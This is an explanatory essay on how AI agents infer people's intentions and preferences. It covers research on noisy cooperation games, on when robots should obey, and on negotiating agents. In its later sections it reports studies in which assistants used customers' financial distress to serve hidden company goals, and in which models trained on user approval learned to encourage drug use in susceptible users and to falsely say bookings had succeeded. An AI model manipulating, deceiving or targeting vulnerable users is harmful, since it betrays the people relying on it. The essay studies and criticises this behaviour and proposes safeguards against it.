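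| Claim | Gain from a successful lie | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll collect it on Tuesday" | Almost nothing | 20 true, 0 false | 95% |
| "That's my last offer" | A few hundred pounds | 3 true, 5 false | 40% |
| "I've sent the payment" | The van | None | 50%, or the rate for similar buyers |

Honesty is most informative when a lie would have benefited the speaker greatly and was unlikely to be caught. Motive also helps separate lies from mistakes. If a buyer says Tuesday but turns up on Monday and finds the garage closed, the false claim hurt only the buyer and is almost certainly a mistake. The Diplomacy lie detector used a related measure, how much a sender would gain from a betrayal.

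High-stakes claims are rare, so records of them are usually short. The program can make up for this by limiting what a person can gain from one lie. It might cap a regular buyer's credit at the value of the future business the buyer would lose by cheating. For a whole van, it can wait until the bank confirms the payment.

### Telling a slip from a betrayal

People also fail to do what they meant to do. A courier who misses a collection may be losing interest in the contract or may have had a flat tyre, and a customer who retaliates when the cause was a flat tyre can ruin a good arrangement.

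Researchers study this problem using the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A well-known strategy called Tit-for-Tat cooperates at first, then copies the other player's last move. It works well until a player defects by accident. If both players use it, they then take turns defecting in retaliation until another accident changes the pattern. Over a long game, even a tiny rate of accidents lowers their average from 3 points a round to 2.25.

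The traditional remedy is to forgive some defections at random. Generous Tit-for-Tat does this with a fixed probability, which has to stay below one half under these payoffs. Above that, a player who always defected would average more than the 3 points available from cooperating. Other strategies show contrition by accepting punishment for their own accidental defections without retaliating. But a fixed rate of forgiveness treats a hostile player's defections the same as a friendly player's accidents.

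Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, tested an agent that works out how much forgiveness the evidence supports. It treats the other player's intention as hidden and the move as a noisy sign of it. If a fraction *n* of moves come out wrong, and the agent expects the other player to intend cooperation with probability *p*, then after seeing a defection,

P(meant to cooperate) = n × p ÷ [n × p + (1 − n) × (1 − p)]

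A defection is more likely than not to be an accident only if p, the agent's estimate of the probability that the other player meant to cooperate, is greater than 1 − n, where n is the noise rate. With 5% noise, the agent had learned to expect cooperation 95.4% of the time after a round in which both players meant to cooperate. A single defection was then 52% likely to be an accident, so the agent could forgive it. With 15% noise, the agent expected cooperation only 76% of the time, and a defection was only 36% likely to be an accident.

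The researchers compared this agent with a similar one that assumed every move was intended. Each played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often both players cooperated in games of 1,000 rounds, when the agents planned five rounds ahead and revised their model of the other player every 50 rounds. The last column shows the highest rate that two players who always meant to cooperate could expect.

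| Moves that came out wrong | Agent that infers intent | Agent that takes moves at face value | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 62% | 90% |
| 10% | 74% | 58% | 81% |

How often the agents revised their models mattered even more than whether they inferred intent. When they revised every five rounds instead of every 50, both kinds cooperated in only 16% of rounds at 5% noise, because they kept reacting to short runs of bad luck.

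In longer games of 5,000 rounds, the advantage disappeared by about 10% noise. At 15%, cooperation between the agents that infer intent fell to 25%, below the level of the simpler agents. Accurate inference made feuds worse, because once one agent retaliated on purpose, the other correctly recognised the hostile intent and retaliated too.

Inferring intent also helped less against other opponents. Mahadew and Shock report a consistent advantage against Tit-for-Tat, but in their shorter games it was only 0.01 points a round at 5% noise (2.78 compared with 2.77) and disappeared at 10%. Against a player who repeats a move that scored well and otherwise switches, both agents learned to exploit the opponent, but the forgiving one took longer and scored slightly less. The two agents did about equally well in the Stag Hunt, a game in which nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The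 agent has no exploitation to guard against there, so it matters less whether a defection was deliberate.

The comparison is biased towards the agent that infers intent, because the researchers gave only that agent the exact rate of accidents. A customer rarely knows how often couriers get flat tyres, and one who overestimates the rate will keep forgiving a courier who has stopped trying.

### When should an agent just obey?

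An agent that doubts its model of its principal can fall back on obeying orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when this is wise. In its simulation, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and usually but not always picks a good one. The robot learns from the orders how much the person cares about each of ten features of an action, such as its speed or cost, and can then obey or do something else.

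If a robot's model of a person is right, acting on what it infers the person wants works at least as well on average as blind obedience, and better whenever the person makes mistakes. The robot can gain this advantage only by disobeying, since an obedient robot carries out every mistaken order. The advantage is eventually largest with the most erratic people, but the robot also takes longest to learn what they want because their orders are weaker evidence of it.

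The result can reverse if the robot doesn't know about something the person cares about. Suppose a kitchen robot considers only speed and effort, and its owner tells it to carry a tray the long way round because a dog is asleep in the hall. The robot concludes that the order is a mistake because the route is slow and tiring. In the simulation, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary at first, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

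Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to test whether it has the right features. It obeys all of the first ten orders, and for each one it works out what it would have done if that were the only order it had ever received. A single order nearly always makes sense under some set of priorities, so a robot with the right features should choose the ordered action almost every time. The kitchen robot would choose differently, because no combination of speed and effort makes the long way round the best route. It should then conclude that its list is incomplete and keep obeying. In the simulation, this test helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others after the first ten orders.

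An agent can apply the same reasoning to any disagreement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that its model lacks something important. With a good model, the agent would disagree with 5% of orders, and with a flawed one, 40%. When it first disagrees with an order, the chance that its model is flawed rises to 67%. If the agent is right in 90% of disagreements when its model is good and only 10% when its model is flawed, its alternative has a 37% chance of being better than the order, so it should obey. After 50 orders with only two disagreements, the agent could be almost certain that its model is good, and its next objection would deserve serious attention.

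An agent can take an objection seriously without acting on it. The simulated robot could only obey or disobey, but the kitchen robot could ask why it should go the long way round. The simulation also treats orders only as evidence of what the person wants. When an instruction is also the user's own decision, an assistant needs a stronger reason to depart from it than a slightly better guess about her interests.

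Obedience is a poor fallback when an order comes from someone without the authority to give it, would harm other people, or is an obvious slip with permanent effects. Milli and colleagues say a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

How an agent declines also matters. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot can comply, express concern, or say that it can't lift the crate safely but could fetch a trolley. Offering the trolley serves the supervisor's purpose and leaves the decision to them, which matters because they may know that the crate is half empty. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) adds that machines are sometimes wrong too, so operators shouldn't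 always accept a refusal.

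## When does reading people become exploiting them?

A buyer writes to the van seller's program: "My van broke down yesterday and I have deliveries on Monday. Could I collect yours tomorrow?" She is probably in a hurry, and the program can use that to get the paperwork ready tonight or to charge her more.

Suppose 30% of buyers need a van within days and would pay up to £9,900, while the rest would pay up to £9,500. The seller's minimum is £9,200. If the program asks £9,500, any buyer will accept, and the seller gets £300 above her minimum. If it asks £9,900, she gets £700 above her minimum, but only from a buyer in a hurry, so the average gain is 0.3 × £700 = £210. With no other information, the program should ask £9,500.

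Suppose 40% of buyers in a hurry send a message like this one, and 5% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the chance that she is in a hurry from 30% to 77%. Asking £9,900 now gains £542 on average, so a program that maximizes only the seller's income will raise the price by £400.

The buyer gets nothing for her £400. When the program offered early collection for an extra £150, a buyer could refuse and still buy the van at the ordinary price. This buyer pays more only because she explained her situation. If buyers learn this, they will stop mentioning deadlines, and the program won't be able to help those who have them.

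An agent exploits a person when it uses what it infers about them against their interests. The same inference can often be used to help them. An assistant that notices its user doesn't know what is filling her laptop can show her the old installers taking up space, or it can sell her storage she doesn't need. If it notices that she is easily swayed, it can present her options more carefully or push the one that earns its maker a commission.

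### Reading need from a conversation

An AI agent shopping for someone can reveal how much that person would pay, even if nobody mentions a figure. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) ran 720 conversations in which one agent bought headphones from another. Half of the buying agents were given a description of their customer, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget or a serious audiophile. The researchers had privately assigned each description a spending limit between $50 and $500. The other half were given a dollar limit and told to keep it secret. A third agent then read each conversation and estimated the limit.

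For every extra $100 in the true limit, the estimate rose by about $100 when the buying agent had a description, but by only $21 when it had a secret budget. Removing jobs, lifestyles and financial words from the transcripts reduced the $100 rise only to $93, because the agents still revealed the limit through how they shopped. The student's agent, for example, hesitated over whether better headphones were worth another $40.

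The researchers set these limits from their own judgements about types of customer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the agents may have shared the same stereotypes. The selling agent was also told not to push expensive products, so the experiment shows that a seller could learn a buyer's limit but not that it would profit. *PrefBench* (2026) tests language models as sellers facing buyers whose limits and patience are hidden. It found that the share of negotiations ending in a deal can greatly overstate how well a model sets prices.

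*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of exploitation. One of its simulated airline customers had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and mentioned that money was extremely tight. Without other instructions, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When a hidden instruction told it to promote the voucher, it gave her shortage of money as a reason to take the voucher.

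The researchers built 540 scenarios like this. They recorded which of two options each model preferred, then made the other option the company's hidden goal. Some customers mentioned a difficulty, while matched customers said the opposite, such as that money was no issue. Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do it.

In the nine openly available models, a direct instruction raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. In the newest Gemini model, the differences were 21.6 and 19.4 points. However, customers who said they understood little were slightly less likely to get such replies than those who claimed some knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol largely avoided this behaviour, promoting the hidden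 goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

Jiang and colleagues measured only what assistants wrote, so their results don't show what customers then did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of more than 10,000 people, found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. But an AI's hidden goals can affect people's choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. According to Jiang and colleagues, a hidden objective made people's odds of choosing an inferior option five to eight times higher, yet they rated the advisers as helpful.

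### Learning to single out susceptible users

A model can learn to exploit people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win the approval of simulated users. The model talked to users with problems such as addiction, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised users who were considering something risky, and answered political questions. After each round, the researchers reinforced the sixteenth of conversations that users had rated highest and discouraged the sixteenth they had rated lowest.

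When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political views. Since most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, the researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the other 98% appropriately.

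At first, notes about each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent. But the model learned even faster when the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model could learn without a concept of vulnerability because it only needed something that predicted approval.

In another version, half of the users were susceptible, but there were no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer who was susceptible from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Its problem resembled the van seller's, because encouraging harm was worthwhile only if the user was likely enough to reward it. When it misjudged users, some who wanted sound advice got harmful advice.

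The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but the therapy model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. The booking model stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

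Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users. Such tests would miss the problem unless they included the kind of user the model had learned to target.

Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens later trained 11 older models in adapted versions of three of the settings (*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026). They used a method that mainly reinforces answers a model already tends to give. Models again learned to treat susceptible users worse. Larger models exploited users less in therapy conversations but more in the other two settings.

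Follow-up tests suggest this is because larger models were more careful when their instructions described them as therapists and their users as vulnerable, but were also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training behaved about as badly in therapy conversations as the smallest safety-trained models, so the protection there came from safety training rather than size.

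Hiding users' wishes from a model can keep it from targeting particular users but spread the harm to others. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the models excused 3 to 4 percentage points more of the posters whom readers had blamed.

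The model could still tell the two kinds of post apart, but it had lowered its standard for everyone. Asking it to be honest made almost no difference. Excuses for people at fault rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they didn't. When the training instead stated users' goals, the model excused validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other people.

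All three training studies used simulated users, but companies also train on real users' reactions, as OpenAI did before withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's engineers improved chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to increase engagement. They chose some training examples by predicting whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, although paid annotators' judgements supplied the main reward. The paper doesn't show that this led to targeting. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes AI more persuasive, with some studies finding a gain of about 3 percentage points and others little or none.

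### When one side has a better agent

A person can also lose out just because the other side's agent bargains better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

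For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent lost its owner roughly an eighth of the price on each trade. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

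The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. By then, participants had seen the results of all four runs, but not which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

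The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap belongings, and a loss of $2 is easy to miss. The result also doesn't show that Opus exploited anyone's weaknesses. In one case, Opus sold a ruby for more than Haiku did, partly because it opened at $60 while Haiku had asked for $40. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the prices people had asked for, so people with weaker agents could not easily make up the difference by giving tougher instructions.

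### What does an agent owe, and to whom?

An agent owes the most to its principal. The van seller's program should try to get her a good price, keep her minimum secret and tell her the truth about the offers it receives. It should not use what it learns about her to benefit someone else, for example by rushing her into a cheap sale because its maker earns a fee on every deal.

The program doesn't have to offer the buyer a low price or tell her everything the seller knows. But it must be honest with her, and it should not take advantage of her when she is in no state to protect herself.

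Bystanders have not agreed to anything. The buyer can accept worn brakes in return for a discount, but she can't accept the risk on behalf of the cyclists she will drive past. If she mentions that her driver is ill, the program should not keep that information to use when he comes to buy his own van.

People may not know which role they are in. The airline customer asked for advice and received what looked like advice, but the assistant was working for the airline. An agent that invites someone to rely on its judgement should accept some of an adviser's duties to that person, whoever pays for the agent.

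The first argument for letting a negotiator use its inferences is loyalty to the principal. A human agent who failed to notice that a buyer was in a hurry would cost the seller £400. Buyers use inferences too, and one who learned that the seller was moving abroad on Friday would probably offer less. Inference can also help both sides. If a buyer can afford only £9,300, a program that asks everyone for £9,500 will lose the sale, while one that infers her limit can offer her the van at a price both sides prefer to no deal.

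This argument holds only if the buyer knows she is bargaining. It fails if the program poses as a neutral adviser, asks about her deadline "so we can help" and then uses the answer to raise the price. She would have kept the deadline to herself if she had known she was bargaining. Deception is the strongest objection because it applies even when the buyer is capable and the loss is small.

Vulnerability is harder to define. A buyer whose van has broken down has worse alternatives, but she can still judge whether £9,900 is worth paying. Panic, grief or dementia can impair that judgement, so her agreement is weaker evidence that the deal is good for her. Extreme need can matter even when the buyer is thinking clearly, as when she needs to buy water after a flood.

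Unequal ability is a weaker objection by itself, since skilled negotiators have always done better than unskilled ones. But people can often tell when they face a professional, and can hire one themselves, whereas participants in Project Deal seemed unaware of any disadvantage. A program can also try a tactic on thousands of buyers and keep whatever works, which makes any deception or use of people's vulnerabilities much more harmful.

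### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerabilities related to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Both bans apply only to systems that have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, with fines of up to 7% of a company's global annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*.

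Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. A company whose chatbot had learned to target susceptible users could not defend itself by saying it had only trained for approval.

But every condition has to be met, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. The £400 increase on the van would probably fall outside both bans, because being in a hurry is not a listed vulnerability and the harm may not be significant. The airline customer's case is closer because her money problems might count as an economic situation, but she would lose only $270. A chatbot that encouraged a dependent user to take drugs would be a much clearer violation.

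Article 5(1)(b) does not list anxiety, loneliness or inexperience either, although a system that used them deceptively could still break the first ban. Neither ban forbids personalised prices as such or protects people with weaker agents. Other laws, such as consumer and data protection laws, may fill some of these gaps. The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 means.

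### Limits, disclosure and the objection test

The most direct safeguard is to limit what an inference can affect. The van program could use the buyer's deadline to arrange collection but not to set the price. Deleting her sentence about Monday would not be enough, because Alavi and Nozari could still estimate limits after removing such details. It would be safer to have separate software set the price from the van's condition and recent sales, without access to the conversation, although that software could not recognise the buyer who can afford only £9,300.

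The seller or a regulator can test such a limit by sending the program pairs of messages that differ in one sentence, much as Jiang and colleagues did. If buyers who mention a Monday deadline receive quotes averaging £9,800, and otherwise identical buyers receive £9,500, the program is charging for urgency, regardless of its instructions. This test would miss a model that had lowered its standards for everyone. Detecting that requires an outside standard, such as the forum readers' verdicts that Zhang and colleagues used.

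Buyers can protect themselves too. Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an intermediary that hides who is shopping, though the agent may then find products that suit the buyer less well.

Disclosure helps mainly against deception. A program could begin by saying, "I work for the seller, and I may use what you tell me to set the price." The buyer could then decide whether to mention her deadline. The warning would be less useful to someone too distressed to act on it, and it depends on the company being honest.

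Outsiders can't easily check that honesty. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise replies that exploit a customer's situation, and it was 83% accurate when given both the customer's message and the reply. Detecting whether a company's hidden goal had caused the reply was much harder. When companies told assistants to conceal the goal, software tested on unfamiliar models ranked a reply caused by the goal above one with no such cause just 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training it on several styles of instruction, including concealment, raised this to 84%. The researchers suggest that platforms could require companies to register their assistants' commercial goals, so that an auditor could look them up.

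An agent can also ask whether the person would object if they knew what it had inferred and how it was using that inference. The van buyer would be glad that the program had prepared the paperwork early and angry about the £400. But she might also object to ordinary bargaining, such as the seller holding out for £9,500. A fairer test is whether she would object to the method after accepting that the program works for the seller. She would probably accept that it learns from her counteroffers, but not that it offers help in order to find out how desperate she is.

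Asking whether the person would object is too lenient a test when people enjoy what harms them. The susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' study approved of the encouragement they received, so the agent should consider whether they would still approve after living with the consequences. The agent may judge this poorly. When the researchers had a trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. If an agent or its maker profits from an inference, someone else should decide whether the person would object.
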